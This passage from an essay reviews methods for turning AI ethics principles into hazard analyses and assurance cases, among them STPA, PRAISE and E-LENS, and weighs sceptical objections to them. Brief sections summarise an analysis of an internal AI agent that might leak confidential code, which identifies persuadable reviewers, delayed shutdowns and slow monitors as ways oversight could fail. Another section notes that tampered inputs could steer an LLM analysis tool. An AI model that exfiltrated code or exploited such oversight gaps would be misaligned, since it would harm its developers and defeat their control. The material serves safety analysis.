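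For the storyboard case, the lead author interviewed eight people and ran a workshop with 15 participants. Many of the unsafe control actions were failures of coordination between the team that sets rules for responsible AI and the team that builds the product. In one scenario, the responsible AI team has too many reviews and delivers its requirements late, so the product team launches with filter settings from an older product. The filters may then block harmless prompts or let harmful pictures through. Other hazards came from filters designed around English. One of these, the filters' effect on how vocabulary changes, was new as far as the researchers knew.

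Rismani and colleagues claim four benefits for PHASE:

- Analysts can find hazards in the whole system. Somebody who audited only the sepsis model might find its accuracy and fairness acceptable, but a doctor who trusted it too much could still misdiagnose a baby.
- They can take account of social factors. They have to list the losses first, so other people can see that privacy is missing and object.
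- They can trace a harm to someone able to prevent it. A misdiagnosis might come from a gap in the data that nobody told the developers about, from poor training of the model, from a doctor who misunderstood the alarm, or from a combination of these.
- They can keep the analysis up to date. When a developer retrains a model, analysts can revise the affected part of the diagram and look for new hazards there.

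The case studies support the first benefit best, since several of the hazards clearly involve more than one component. The last benefit is closer to a prediction, because none of the case studies followed a system through an update. The evidence for all four benefits is mainly the researchers' own reflections. The lead author carried out the analyses and then judged, with the co-authors, what the method had contributed.

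### STPA for frontier AI

*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) applied the method to the companies that build the most advanced models. Their safety frameworks at the time mentioned workshops and expert forecasts, but no systematic way of finding hazards. Mylius started from other researchers' sketch of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough. The sketch concerned an AI agent that helps with a company's internal research and might try to leak confidential code.

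The analysis added causes that the sketch had not made explicit. Some were technical, such as a software bug that nobody checks for. Others were human or organisational. A reviewer might be open to persuasion. Managers might put off a shutdown to finish a project, leaving a working safeguard unused, and security staff might lack the authority to overrule them.

This is useful but fairly weak evidence for STPA in particular. The sketch was never meant to be exhaustive, and Mylius accepts that another systematic method might have found the same causes.

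Carlucci and colleagues used STPA and two related methods to study how such a company governs its own use of AI. They modeled a typical developer from public documents and found that these documents often leave out who is in charge. For example, the documents identify who can expand the use of a model inside the company, but not who can reduce it, who can pause a model, or who handles incident reports. Companies may well have such people without disclosing it. But if they don't, this is a serious gap in accountability and human oversight that testing the model wouldn't reveal.

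Delays were another problem. If a monitoring system takes 30 minutes to raise an alarm, an agent may have made many changes to the company's code by then.

### Objections to STPA

STPA's main weakness is that its results depend heavily on the analyst, starting with the choice of losses. The PHASE guideline's running example is COMPAS, software that predicts for a judge whether a defendant will commit another crime. The example lists four losses: the vendor's reputation, justice, the judge's credibility and privacy. The defendant's freedom isn't on the list, although "loss of justice" presumably covers it. An analyst who started with the defendant might have put freedom first and looked for different hazards.

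The diagrams also show every relationship as control and feedback. Rismani and colleagues admit that this limits how well the diagrams can represent shared decisions or social influence. The relationship between a nurse and a patient, for instance, would be hard to draw.

Carlucci and colleagues reply that all qualitative safety methods involve judgement, and that these methods let other people audit it. This is a reasonable defence, since any reader can notice that a list of four losses doesn't mention freedom. Rismani and colleagues suggest that several analysts, preferably with different backgrounds, each make a list and then compare them.

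The other common objection is cost. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) calls STPA labour-intensive and names cost, rather than value, as the main limit on a research programme to use it from the earliest stages of design. In reply, Mylius points to a trial at Google in which two engineers, working part-time on an STPA for five months, found defects that had probably contributed to at least four major incidents, which an earlier analysis could have prevented. The storyboard analysis took only 10 to 12 hours per stage, though that figure seems to leave out the interviews. That amount of work seems reasonable for a hospital's X-ray model, though probably not for low-stakes software.

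Language models could do some of the work, but they introduce new hazards. In *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, the researchers built a language-model tool for this purpose and ran an STPA on it. They found, among other hazards, that someone could steer the analysis by tampering with the system description, and that the tool could email a report with unresolved errors.

### Arguing that a system is ethically acceptable

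An STPA ends with a list of safety requirements, but even if the hospital meets all of them, someone still has to decide whether to use the model. In aviation, defence and other heavily regulated industries, safety engineers often prepare for that decision with an assurance case, a structured argument that uses evidence to show that a specific claim about a system is true in a stated context. Britain's offshore industry adopted such cases after the Piper Alpha oil platform exploded in 1988.

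STPA can supply much of the content. Mylius describes a pattern whose top claim is that the system is safe to deploy. The next claims are that the company has prevented each loss and each hazard, and the bottom level is evidence that it has dealt with the loss scenarios.

Porter, Habli and colleagues (2022), in *A Principles-Based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems*, replace the claim about safety with one about ethics. Their pattern, PRAISE, is a template for arguing that it is ethically acceptable to use a particular system for a particular purpose in a particular place. Drawing on the social contract tradition in philosophy, they define "ethically acceptable" to mean that nobody affected could reasonably reject the decision to use the system.

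The top claim depends directly on a claim about justice, that the system distributes benefits, risks and limits on autonomy equitably. Three other arguments supply the information for it:

| Argument | What it has to show | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Beneficence | Each group that is supposed to benefit really does | Data on how likely each benefit is; consultation on how much it matters to the group; monitoring |
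| Non-maleficence | The system causes no unjustified harm to any group | Data on how likely each harm is; an assessment of its severity; monitoring |
| Autonomy | The system doesn't unduly manipulate or deceive people, and responds to reasons they would endorse; they can give informed consent and stop the system | Consultation during design and before release; proof that people have the time, knowledge and skills to step in |

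Each argument produces a matrix that shows what happens to every group. The principle of transparency supports all the arguments, because readers can't judge them without enough true, relevant and clear information. Porter and colleagues leave responsibility for a separate argument.

Their example is an imaginary robo-taxi service that takes passengers from a railway station to other parts of a city. One question about autonomy is whether the taxi takes account of what its passengers care about. Someone travelling alone at night, for example, might not want it to stop for a drunken stag party.

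A company could use FMEA or STPA to find the hazards for the non-maleficence argument, so PRAISE doesn't have to replace either. But a list of hazards can't show that a system does any good. If the robo-taxis never hurt anybody but usually drove around empty, every risk in the register might be tolerable, yet the ethics case would still fail because the operator couldn't show that anyone benefits. The operator can't rely on optimistic forecasts either. Porter and colleagues quote the philosopher Hansson's rule that "real risks cannot be traded for hypothetical benefits".

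The beneficence argument therefore rules out harmless but pointless systems, which pass under the expert group's four principles. It also requires the operator to identify who benefits, which a company can easily avoid if it only has to claim its product is good for society.

### How PRAISE deals with unequal benefits and burdens

In a simplified form, the benefits and risks of the robo-taxi service might look like this:

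| Group | Benefits | Remaining risks |
|---|---|---|
| Passengers | Easier and perhaps cheaper travel | Injury, stress, loss of privacy |
| Pedestrians and residents | Safer streets, cleaner air | Injury, unwanted filming, software that is worse at detecting some groups of people |
| Human taxi drivers | None without compensation | Loss of work |
| Developer and operator | Income | Legal claims, financial losses, damage to reputation |

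The team first looks for unfair combinations of roles. No group should bear risks without any benefit, and a group that gets only a small benefit should get more or be compensated. Nobody who bears a risk should have their autonomy unduly limited. The taxi drivers bear risks without any benefit, so the operator might have to pay for retraining or find them other jobs. If the team can't remove an unfair combination, Porter and colleagues assume that deploying the system would be wrong.

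This is much stricter than the weighted totals of the Analytic Hierarchy Process, in which a large enough gain for passengers could make up for any loss to drivers.

The team then checks whether the service would entrench existing inequalities. For instance, disabled people might be unable to use the taxis, or poorer residents might have to travel further to find affordable transport.

Experts from several fields discuss what remains with the people affected, or with representatives those people trust. They use reflective equilibrium, a method associated with John Rawls. They go back and forth between ethical principles, their intuitions about the case, and technical, financial and legal considerations, adjusting the plan until nobody has to accept an unpalatable compromise. In the example, they might agree to the service on condition that the council publishes air quality data and reconsiders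 the service if pollution exceeds an agreed limit.

The verdict can depend on how the team divides people into groups. In the X-ray example, patients with routine X-rays wait longer and gain nothing. If they count as a separate group, that group bears only risk and the hospital couldn't use the model. If the team instead puts everyone who needs an X-ray in one group, they all benefit from the chance that the model will move them up if their case is urgent.

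The second grouping seems fairer, since patients don't know in advance whether their case is urgent. But it hides that the model misses urgent X-rays most often in bedridden patients. A team should therefore try several groupings and explain its choice.

PRAISE's biggest practical weakness is measurement. Porter and colleagues acknowledge that they have no settled way to measure non-financial benefits, psychological harm or limits on autonomy. An operator has to show that its taxis don't unduly influence how residents behave, but the pattern doesn't specify how much influence is undue.

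Porter and colleagues reply that the team can record its uncertainty in the matrices and consider it in the discussion, and that PRAISE is meant to support human judgement rather than replace it. They also hoped that real cases would lead to better measures. The reply is fair, but it means the result depends heavily on who takes part in the discussion. They worry that the richest and most powerful parties could dominate it, so they recommend adequate representation for the most vulnerable groups and an independent participant, such as an ethicist, to keep the discussion on track.

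A company that writes the case for its own product also has an incentive to leave out awkward evidence. The best safeguard is that the argument is explicit, so the taxi drivers' union can check the evidence for the claim that drivers will get adequate compensation and dispute it.

### E-LENS: from a loss to evidence

In *E-LENS*, Zhou and Chen (2025) combine the two approaches in an online platform. They use STPA to derive ethical requirements, then build an assurance case to show that a system meets them. Their case study of a tool that shortlists job applicants describes the procedure but reports no results. Their only full trace from a loss to evidence is for AI systems in general. The last column of the table applies that trace to the fictional hospital whose software ranks nurses' applications.

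| Step | Entry in E-LENS | Example in recruitment |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | The system can't explain its choice in a way that all users understand | A rejected nurse can't find out why |
| Hazard | Explanations are wrong | The stated reasons aren't the ones that lowered her rank |
| Unethical action | The system provides a wrong explanation | The software reports too little experience, but an employment gap lowered her rank |
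| Possible causes | Wrong explanation method, wrong settings, unsuitable data or missing documentation | The developers set up the explanation method with applications from doctors |
| Constraint | The system must not provide a wrong explanation | The software must name the factors that really lowered her rank |
| Requirement | The system displays how faithful its explanations are | The screen shows how often the stated reason really affects the ranking |
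| Evidence | Algorithmic evaluation | Engineers change the stated factor in 200 applications and count how often the rank changes |

The same unethical action leads to three more requirements. The system must show an explanation next to each result, the data used to test faithfulness must resemble the real applications, and the developers must document their methods. Zhou and Chen give each requirement its own verification method, such as a demonstration or a test of the system from the outside.

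On the platform, the supplier answers questions about the requirements and provides evidence. An independent expert, the validator, comments on each answer. The question stays red until the validator is satisfied, and a regulator can then send the case back. Transparency has three parts (traceability, communication and explainability), and a system that fails any of them fails transparency as a whole. A good result on one part therefore can't offset a bad result on another, as it can with TAI-PRM's averages.

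The trace is easy to follow, but the requirement is weaker than the constraint it comes from. The software has to display how faithful its explanations are, but there is no minimum level. If the stated reason mattered in only 10% of cases, the software could meet this requirement by showing "10%". Another rule requires the system to produce a new explanation if users aren't satisfied with how faithful the first one is. But Zhou and Chen define users as people who rely on AI to inform their decisions. Here those are the recruiters, and a recruiter who just wants a short list may never complain. The nurse is at most a member of the general public, a group Zhou and Chen leave out of their diagram of how stakeholders depend on one another.

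E-LENS also lacks some advantages of the methods it combines. Four of its eight losses for transparency are missing documents, which are failures to meet a requirement rather than things a nurse would mind losing. The platform concentrates on transparency, fairness, accountability and privacy, so unlike PRAISE it doesn't require an argument that the shortlisting tool benefits anyone.

The main weakness of E-LENS is its reliance on questionnaires. Zhou and Chen criticise earlier checklists because most of the questions need only a yes or no. They defend their own by arguing that suppliers must also write explanations, provide evidence and run algorithms that test explainability and fairness, and that a validator can reject an answer as often as necessary. They add that biomedical researchers widely use checklists despite their theoretical weaknesses.

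This is a clear improvement on ticking boxes, but a supplier still only has to answer the questions that someone thought to include. Users can add new principles and questions to the platform, so the hospital could add applicants as stakeholders and "a fair chance of getting the job" as something they could lose. Its staff would then have to examine why the software marks applicants down for employment gaps, as well as whether this is disclosed.

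## The sceptical view: ethical wrongs are not just risks

People who use TAI-PRM, STPA or an ethics assurance case disagree about method, but they agree that careful analysis can deal with most of what might be ethically wrong with an AI system. Sceptics doubt this. Their objections are independent, so each needs its own answer.

### Acceptable risk and trustworthiness

Danish authorities used an algorithm to profile families and find vulnerable children early, and Dutch authorities used another to predict welfare fraud in marginalised neighbourhoods. Both projects drew widespread criticism and ended. An engineer could have measured either system's error rate and called the remaining risk acceptable, but the people being scored would still have had reason to ask who had agreed to the scoring and whether anyone would listen if they challenged a wrong score.

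Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt (2023), in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and the European Union AI act*, argue that EU policy wrongly treats trustworthy AI as the same thing as AI with acceptable risks. They trace this idea to the expert group's 2019 guidelines, which already used acceptability as a threshold, for instance in asking developers to prevent "unacceptable harm". In 2020 the European Commission named lack of trust as a main reason why people were slow to adopt AI. Its 2021 proposal for the AI Act then linked trust to acceptable risk by banning systems with unacceptable risks, requiring the remaining risk of high-risk systems to be acceptable, and presenting an assessment before sale as the way to ensure "a high level of trustworthiness".

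On their account, trustworthiness builds up over time through checks, communication and accountability, so no system can have it when it goes on sale. It also depends on the institution that uses the system. Somebody also has to judge which risks are acceptable. The proposal left that mostly to developers, and its list of roles left out the people a system makes decisions about. Knowing more about the technology doesn't by itself entitle experts to more say in which risks other people bear.

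Laux and colleagues searched two research databases in April 2022 to find out what makes people trust public bodies that use AI. They found 541 papers and kept 71, of which 38 were mainly about what ought to earn trust and 33 about what earns it in practice. They then closely analysed the 22 papers that dealt most directly with citizens' trust in institutions, 13 from the first group and nine from the second.

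The 13 normative papers mostly favoured participation and public accountability, such as a right to challenge decisions and an independent ombudsman. The findings of the nine empirical papers were less consistent. Yalcin and colleagues found that US residents trusted human judges more than algorithmic ones, but Kennedy and colleagues found that people gave more weight to an algorithm's advice than to an expert's. In Japan, Aoki found that people trusted a chatbot less with questions about parenting than about sorting waste. Neither use was high-risk under the proposed Act, so its tiers would not have reflected a difference that mattered to the public.

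Aoki also found that more people trusted a care plan prepared with AI if they heard that a human was still involved. Laux and colleagues point out that this assurance might work even if the human had almost no influence on the plan. An organisation could therefore win trust it doesn't deserve. None of the nine studies had participants from the EU, so they are weak evidence about how Europeans will react to the Act.

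Most people can't check a model themselves, so Laux and colleagues want impartial intermediaries to do it. They doubt that the Act's outside assessors will always be impartial, because developers pay the assessors and seem free to choose among them.

Ho and Caals (2024), in *How the EU AI Act Seeks to Establish an Epistemic Environment*, reply directly to this criticism. On their reading, the Act uses acceptable risk to align AI systems with regulation, not to define trustworthiness. In their view, people are asked to trust a whole arrangement, which includes regulators, fines, a panel of independent scientists and a forum where civil society has seats. If that arrangement finds and punishes untrustworthy behaviour, trusting it can be reasonable even though some AI systems in it are bad.

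This is a fair defence of the Act, but it does little for a company that follows the chain by itself, because no regulator or forum backs a risk register. The company's best reply is to claim less. For example, a factory can stop a robot arm from hitting people without claiming that this makes the robot trustworthy. It can also let the workers help decide which risks are acceptable, although the chain doesn't require this.

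### What medicine has and AI development lacks

In *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, Mittelstadt (2019) criticises an earlier link in the chain from principles to hazards. At least 84 initiatives had published ethical principles for AI by then, and many of the lists resembled the principles of medical ethics. Mittelstadt argues that such principles work in medicine because of conditions that AI development lacks. The chain would overcome this objection if it supplied those conditions.

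One difference between medicine and AI development is that doctors and patients both want the patient to get better, and doctors have a fiduciary duty, which is a legal duty to put somebody else's interests first. An AI company's main duty is to its shareholders, while the person affected may be a defendant or somebody applying for insurance. Mittelstadt concludes that putting principles into practice becomes a competition between interests rather than a joint effort. Turning principles into requirements and then into hazards doesn't change this, because an engineer named as the owner of a hazard answers to the company, not to the defendant.

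Medicine also has a long professional history. The American Medical Association's code dates from 1847 and at first reflected a rather paternalistic idea of doing good, but later versions give far more weight to patients' autonomy. Scandals such as the Tuskegee syphilis study led to new rules for research. The chain helps a little here, because a shared catalogue of failure modes can preserve the lessons of past mistakes. Mittelstadt recommends case studies of real systems for a similar purpose. But a catalogue of failures doesn't describe what a good developer does when, for example, a manager wants to launch before the tests are finished.

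The lack of proven methods for turning principles into practice is the most serious point for the chain, which is meant to be such a method. Philosophers call "fairness" and "dignity" essentially contested concepts because reasonable people can go on disagreeing about what they mean. Almost everybody can agree that AI should be fair, but this agreement does not support any particular limit on differences between groups. Mittelstadt therefore argues that each stage of translation needs its own justification.

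Writing down the stages of the chain makes it easier to ask for those justifications but doesn't provide them. Whether the method can be called proven is a factual question that depends on whether different people get similar results with it and whether it changes what they build.

Finally, doctors can lose their licence and be sued by patients, while a software engineer expelled by a professional body can usually keep working. Mittelstadt cites a 2018 study by McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill, which found that the code of ethics of the ACM, a large computing association, had little effect on the decisions of software engineers and students. A meta-analysis of research on codes in general found that merely having one had no discernible effect. Codes made a difference only when organisations enforced them and made them part of their culture.

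A defender of the chain can reply that safety at work never depended on a common aim either. Factory owners and workers often disagreed about whether a machine guard was worth its cost, and guards became normal largely because laws required them. Mittelstadt also accepts that principles have not fully succeeded in medicine. His paper's remedies include licences for developers of high-risk AI, independent audits and better documentation. These are compatible with the chain, and an auditor would find a risk register useful.

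This reply works only if someone outside the company enforces the result. The EU has made some progress since 2019. The AI Act provides for fines, although most duties for high-risk systems don't apply yet. Without enforcement, a tidy register could provide the same "false assurances of ethical or trustworthy AI" that Mittelstadt fears from principles.

### Wronging people without harming them

If a company secretly reads its workers' messages and they never find out, they may be no worse off, but most people would say the company wronged them. Bowen's *Robust Rights and Harmless Wronging* (2022) examines cases in which one person seems to violate another's right against harm without harming them. These cases are a problem for most theories of rights, especially the interest theory, which holds that rights exist to protect people's well-being. They are just as much a problem for a method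 that looks for potential sources of harm.

Suppose a hospital has 400 nurses, and its planning software uses their sick days and shift swaps to predict who is pregnant so that the hospital can arrange cover. Nobody has told the nurses. Two planners see the predictions and delete them every month, and no nurse ever loses a shift or a promotion because of them. If the predictions usually name ten women and the chance of a leak is 1 in 1,000 a year, the expected number of women exposed is 0.01 a year, or one woman per century.

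The expected harm is tiny, but the hospital has taken information that was the nurses' to share. This happens every month when the software works perfectly, so it isn't just a risk. If the hospital asked the nurses first and left out everyone who refused, most of the wrong would disappear, but the chance of a leak would be the same.

TAI-PRM's scoring works badly for this case. The analyst could count the secret prediction as the failure and give it a 10 for occurrence, since it is certain. But the detection score is high only for failures the team is unlikely to notice, and the planners know what they are doing, so detection gets a 1. Even with the maximum severity, the RPN is 10 × 10 × 1 = 100, which is tolerable in the high-risk tier. Under the published ranges, a company never has to treat a wrong it commits knowingly, unless it has ruled out the system before scoring.

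A risk assessment can still include such wrongs in two ways. The first is to widen the meaning of harm. *Why more than what happens matters*, a thesis on the same problem, offers a welfare-based explanation of harmless wronging. If it succeeds, a definition of harm based on well-being may cover more than it seems to. The second is to measure the violation directly. *Assessing Human Rights Risks in AI* (2025) adapts the United Nations' principles for business and rates an effect on rights by its scale, its scope (how many people it reaches), whether anyone can put it right, and its likelihood. For the planning software, the likelihood would be 1, the scope 400 nurses and the chance of a remedy poor, since the planners can't forget what they have read.

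That describes the problem better than an RPN of 100, but it still produces a rating that somebody can weigh against the convenience of planning ahead. The nurses' complaint is that the hospital had no right to weigh the two without them.

### Who bears the risk and who benefits

The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson describes a different problem, which arises even when everyone agrees about the harm. His *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* (2004) gives the example of a gas leak in a chemical factory. If the managers send in the only available repairman, he has a 90% chance of dying. If they let the gas out instead, each of 10,000 neighbours has a 0.1% chance of dying. The expected number of deaths is 0.9 in the first case and 10 in the second, so a standard risk analysis would favour sending in the repairman. Hansson doesn't claim that this is clearly wrong, but argues that a rational manager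 could refuse because it would be unfair to the repairman and infringe his rights.

The calculation can't account for this, because it adds up harms and benefits without regard to whose they are. Hansson's other example is a polluting factory whose economic benefits to Sweden as a whole outweigh the health risks. The neighbours bear all of those risks but get a small share of the benefits.

Hansson starts instead from the idea that everyone has a right not to be exposed to risk by others, and asks when something else can override that right. The answer develops through five rules, each of which repairs a fault in the one before:

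1. Someone may be exposed to a risk if the benefit is greater, whoever gets it. This would allow the Swedish factory to sacrifice its neighbours.
2. The benefit must be greater for the person exposed. This would ban almost all technology, since a pedestrian gains nothing from a stranger's car journey.
3. It is also enough if people expose one another to the same risk and each of them gains overall. Drivers can then accept each other's driving, but people can't exchange different kinds of risk.
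4. The risk must belong to a social system of risk-taking that benefits the person exposed. A neighbour of one factory can then accept its fumes in return for products from another. But this would also allow a society in which one class does all the dangerous work and is barely better off than it would be alone.
5. The system must also be equitable, so that the person exposed gets a fair share of the advantages.

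Under the last rule, a factory has to justify a robot arm to the worker who stands next to it, and showing that the risk is small relative to total profits isn't enough. The worker might get a share of the savings, or a say in where the arm stands. Hansson adds that the right not to be exposed to risk is overridden rather than cancelled, which suggests the factory may still owe the worker something after reducing the risk as far as it can. A risk register entry usually ends with someone accepting the residual risk, and that person is rarely the one exposed to it.

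The chain can be adapted to address part of this criticism. A company could add two columns to its risk register, for who bears each risk and who benefits, and refuse to tolerate any risk whose bearers get no benefit. PRAISE, the ethics assurance pattern, already requires something similar. But this rule would change the evaluation step considerably, because the company could no longer compare a single score with a limit.

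### Can rights come before the scoring?

The most promising defence of the chain is that some rights are absolute limits. A company would first reject any system that violates them, then score the hazards of only the rest. Vyhmeister and colleagues screen systems this way. The expert group's guidelines also support this defence, since they describe some rights, such as human dignity, as "absolute" and not open to balancing.

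This deals well with the planning software. The violation is part of what the software does, so the hospital can identify it from the design without estimating any probabilities. *Foundations for Risk Assessment of AI in Protecting Fundamental Rights* (2025) proposes to quantify the risk first and apply a balancing test afterwards. That order matters because the hospital would already have assigned a small number to the risk to the nurses' right before it applied the balancing test.

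The reply works less well for violations that a system may cause by mistake. Any recruitment tool could discriminate against someone, and any medical model could cause a patient's death. If rights ruled out every chance of a violation, nobody would be allowed to use these systems or, by the same reasoning, to drive a car through a town. Hansson concludes that such a strict view of rights would make human society impossible.

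Hansson cites an objection by the philosopher Robert Nozick to the obvious solution, which is to apply a right only if the probability of violating it is above a threshold. People who believe in rights think that stealing even a penny violates them. Since they accept no minimum size for harms that are certain, it is hard to see how they could justify a minimum probability. The idea of a right doesn't determine whether the threshold should be 1 in 100 or 1 in 1,000,000, so in practice the number is likely to come from a judgement about costs and benefits.

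A company could avoid thresholds by applying absolute limits only to what a system does when it works as intended, and scoring its mistakes as risks. That is probably the best version of the reply, but the distinction is less clear when a system is used many times. British police run about 25,000 face searches a month. Suppose that one search in 10,000 led to a wrongful arrest. A wrongful arrest would be unlikely in any single search, but the chance of at least one in a month would be 92%. Police who knew this would have to expect wrongful arrests, even though they didn't intend them.

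The limits may also be less absolute than they look. The AI Act bans emotion recognition at work but allows it for medical or safety reasons. Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026) argue in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* that the interference with workers' rights is still excessive in the permitted cases, and that legislators allowed them because the purpose is important enough. So legislators did weigh the right against other things, but in advance and in public. This is still better than leaving the decision to a company, because elected legislators have to defend the exception and a company can't move the line to suit its product.

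But someone has to decide which side of the line a system falls on. Under Article 6(3), companies can take a system off the high-risk list if they judge that it poses no significant risk. Gasiola and colleagues warn of "risk hacking", in which companies choose a measurement method that puts their own system in a lower class. The same could happen with the screening that Vyhmeister and colleagues recommend. The hospital's managers would decide whether their own software violates dignity or freedom, and if they saw no harm in the predictions, they could honestly answer no.

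### Duties to do good

A list of hazards has no natural place for good that could have been done but wasn't. Suppose a council spends €200,000 a year on a chatbot for new parents. It is accurate, private and equally good in six languages, but most parents give up on it and phone a midwife. Every risk in the register is tolerable, yet the register has no entry for the chatbot's failure to help most parents, or for the four family workers the council could have paid with the same money.

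The chain also makes cancelling an AI system look better than it is. If the hospital cancels its X-ray model, the model's hazards disappear and the register is empty. But patients with urgent X-rays now wait longer, and nobody has to record the delay.

People outside the field seem to ask about benefits first. The British government's Data Science Partnership studied public attitudes while drafting an ethical framework. Laux and colleagues, citing Drew's report on this work, say that participants first considered a policy's aim and whether data science would add anything to more traditional methods. They weighed the risks only if they accepted that first part. A company that begins with hazards skips these questions about aim and benefit. Shah, whom Laux and colleagues also cite, wants to move from ethics as "negative screening" to asking how AI can serve the public interest.

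The reply is that a company can treat a missing benefit as a failure, as in the X-ray example with its target for waiting times. Under ISO 31000, a company can also make a benefit one of its objectives, so there is no technical obstacle to giving beneficence its own rows in the register.

This answers the objection for benefits that somebody has promised, but it doesn't help much with choosing what to promise. If the council's target were 10,000 conversations a year, the chatbot might meet it easily, and FMEA wouldn't prompt anyone to compare the chatbot with four family workers. For that, the council would need to ask at the screening stage what the system does better than the alternatives. That question would be easy to add, but it isn't about hazards.

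### Which objections defeat the chain

| Objection | Effect on the chain | Does it apply to the rivals? |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable risk isn't trustworthiness | Defeats the claim that the chain makes AI trustworthy, but not the search for hazards | Yes for the AI Act and STPA; less for PRAISE, which involves the people affected |
| AI lacks medicine's aims, norms, methods and accountability | Limits it, since it needs outside enforcement | Yes for STPA and PRAISE; less for the AI Act, which has fines |
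| People can be wronged without harm or made to bear risks for others | Defeats the claim that every ethical concern is a hazard to score | Partly for the AI Act and STPA; least for PRAISE |
| Hazard lists omit duties to do good | Limits it to benefits that somebody has set as targets | Yes for the AI Act and STPA; no for PRAISE |

The most serious objection is that people can be wronged without being harmed, because a more accurate risk score wouldn't address this. Rights-based regulation should handle such wrongs better, and its outright bans do prohibit some of them without weighing the risk. For high-risk systems, however, the EU AI Act lets a company accept a residual risk to fundamental rights. A post on Oxford Law Blogs (2025) calls this "the idiom of product safety, not a bill of rights". Almada and Petit, in *The EU AI Act*, think that combining product safety with fundamental rights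 may not deliver enough of either. The Act is also weak on beneficence. *Truly Risk-Based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* describes the benefits of AI as something to balance against protection, rather than something a company has to deliver.

STPA does somewhat better on harmless wrongs, since analysts can list the nurses' privacy as a loss and don't have to multiply it by a probability. But STPA doesn't help them decide who should bear a risk for whose benefit. PRAISE does best on both points, but only because people discuss the fairness of the whole arrangement, and that discussion is much harder to repeat or check than a score.

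Vyhmeister and González-Castañé's claim that ethical considerations "must" be handled as hazards therefore fails, though it is still plausible that many of them can be. Handling them this way works best for unintended problems that someone can reduce, such as a camera that misses workers in headscarves. It does not work for the planning software, which has no fault for an engineer to find.

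## Do different people draw the same chain?

Suppose two competent teams separately apply the chain to the hospital's X-ray model. One connects beneficence with the long waits at night and recommends hiring a second radiologist. The other never looks at the night shift, but connects justice with the model's errors on bedside X-rays and has the developers retrain the model. In both registers, every control traces back to a moral principle. An auditor who saw only one register couldn't tell how much of it came from the principles and how much from who was on the team.

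If two teams both find that the model misses urgent bedside X-rays but list the problem under different principles, the difference matters mainly when someone has to judge a fix. A more serious difference arises when one team overlooks the problem or scores it as tolerable, because that team's patients then get no protection from it.

There seems to be no published study in which several teams took the same AI system from principles to treatments. The evidence covers one link of the chain at a time, and the best of it comes from hospitals rather than AI developers.

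### From principle to requirement

AIOLIA, an EU-funded research project, comes closest to testing this link. Bayerl, Lawlor and colleagues (2026), in *Operational ethics guidelines on use cases related to human behaviour and cognition*, describe how six groups of academic and industrial partners each took an AI application, chose ethical principles for it and broke every principle into components. Together the groups arrived at 12 principles and 37 components. Several concerns turned up as a principle in one group and as part of a different principle in another:

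| Concern | A principle in its own right | Part of another principle |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy | Virtual assistants | Medical imaging (non-maleficence); deepfake therapy (autonomy) |
| Human oversight | Safety analysis for cars | Medical imaging and detection of harmful content (accountability); virtual assistants (safety); phishing assessment (over-reliance and deskilling) |
| Transparency | Medical imaging; phishing assessment | Detection of harmful content (fairness); virtual assistants (privacy and autonomy); deepfake therapy (autonomy) |

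Bayerl and colleagues conclude that "a tidy principle-based framework is an illusion". That goes a little further than their evidence, because each group had a different application and some of the variation may be justified. For example, therapists who let grieving patients talk to a deepfake of a dead relative may have good reason to treat privacy as part of the patient's autonomy.

A change within the therapy group is more informative, because the group's application stayed the same. The group first chose over-reliance as one of its principles, then replaced it with accountability. The concern remained in the group's final list as "over-attachment and dependency", a component of autonomy. This is only one case, but it suggests that people may agree on a hazard more easily than on the principle it belongs to.

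Links can also change by accident. One summary table lists accuracy, bias and privacy as components of human oversight in the car project. In the groups' own entries, the medical group listed them as components of non-maleficence. This looks like a copying error, but a company that relied on the table would trace its controls to a reason that no group gave.

Published guidelines also differ, so two teams may disagree before they start drawing the chain. *RE-centric Recommendations for the Development of Trustworthy(er) Autonomous Systems* (Ronanki, Cabrero-Daniel and colleagues, 2023) compares how five documents treat 22 principles. They come from IEEE, the Japanese government, UNESCO, the OECD and the EU (the draft AI Act). By the researchers' reading, only accountability, security and transparency get both a clear definition and recommendations in all five. The OECD's document omits human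 oversight, and only the draft Act covers accuracy.

Some of these gaps may be differences in wording, since the OECD's "human-centred values" could include some human oversight. But a team that started from the OECD's list would have to think of oversight on its own.

### How risk taxonomies compare

Teams often begin a hazard search with someone else's list. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar, 2026) cites a count of at least 74 taxonomies of AI risk. Some of these have had little testing. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) lists the methods behind many of them, which include samples of 39, 41 and about 100 incidents.

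Taxonomies also differ in what they classify. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) divides incident taxonomies into those that classify why an incident happened and those that classify what harm it did. Suppose a recruitment tool rejects women because of its training data. A team with a list of causes might record the problem as "unrepresentative data", while a team with a list of harms might record the same problem as "discrimination".

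People can often translate between lists. Eticas, a company that audits algorithms, has mapped its 70 types of risk to 18 other frameworks. Its entry for leaks of personal information matches four of them exactly and two closely, and partly matches an article of the AI Act. With such a mapping, two teams that use different lists could still compare their results.

The same example shows that a severity rating can depend on a detail finer than the list's entries. Eticas rates severity from 0 to 5. A model that reveals data a user typed in earlier gets a 5 if it leaks at least 60% of the time. For data memorised in training, the threshold is 30%, because the user couldn't have known about the exposure. In one test a model leaked typed-in data 51% of the time and got a 4. An analyst who thought the data came from training would have given it a 5. Galdon Clavell and colleagues publish the thresholds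 in full only for this example, so outsiders can't check whether they would give the same grades for most other risks.

A team's background may matter as much as its list. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) analyses 3,555 papers, half from AI ethics and half from AI safety. Researchers in both fields worry about transparency and weak governance, but ethics researchers write more about injustice and harm that has already happened, and safety researchers write more about what future capabilities could do. A language model classified 95% of the papers as barely engaging with the other field. A team of ethicists and a team of safety researchers would therefore probably begin their search in different places. However, one of the two researchers assigned the risk categories from titles and abstracts alone, and it is unclear how far a second reader would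 have agreed.

### Do two teams find the same hazards?

In a 2009 test, two hospital teams from the same English NHS trust separately carried out an FMEA on the use of two antibiotics, vancomycin and gentamicin. Both divided the treatment into five similar steps. Each team listed 50 possible failures, but only 17 were on both lists. They also scored the failures very differently, so they would have fixed different ones first.

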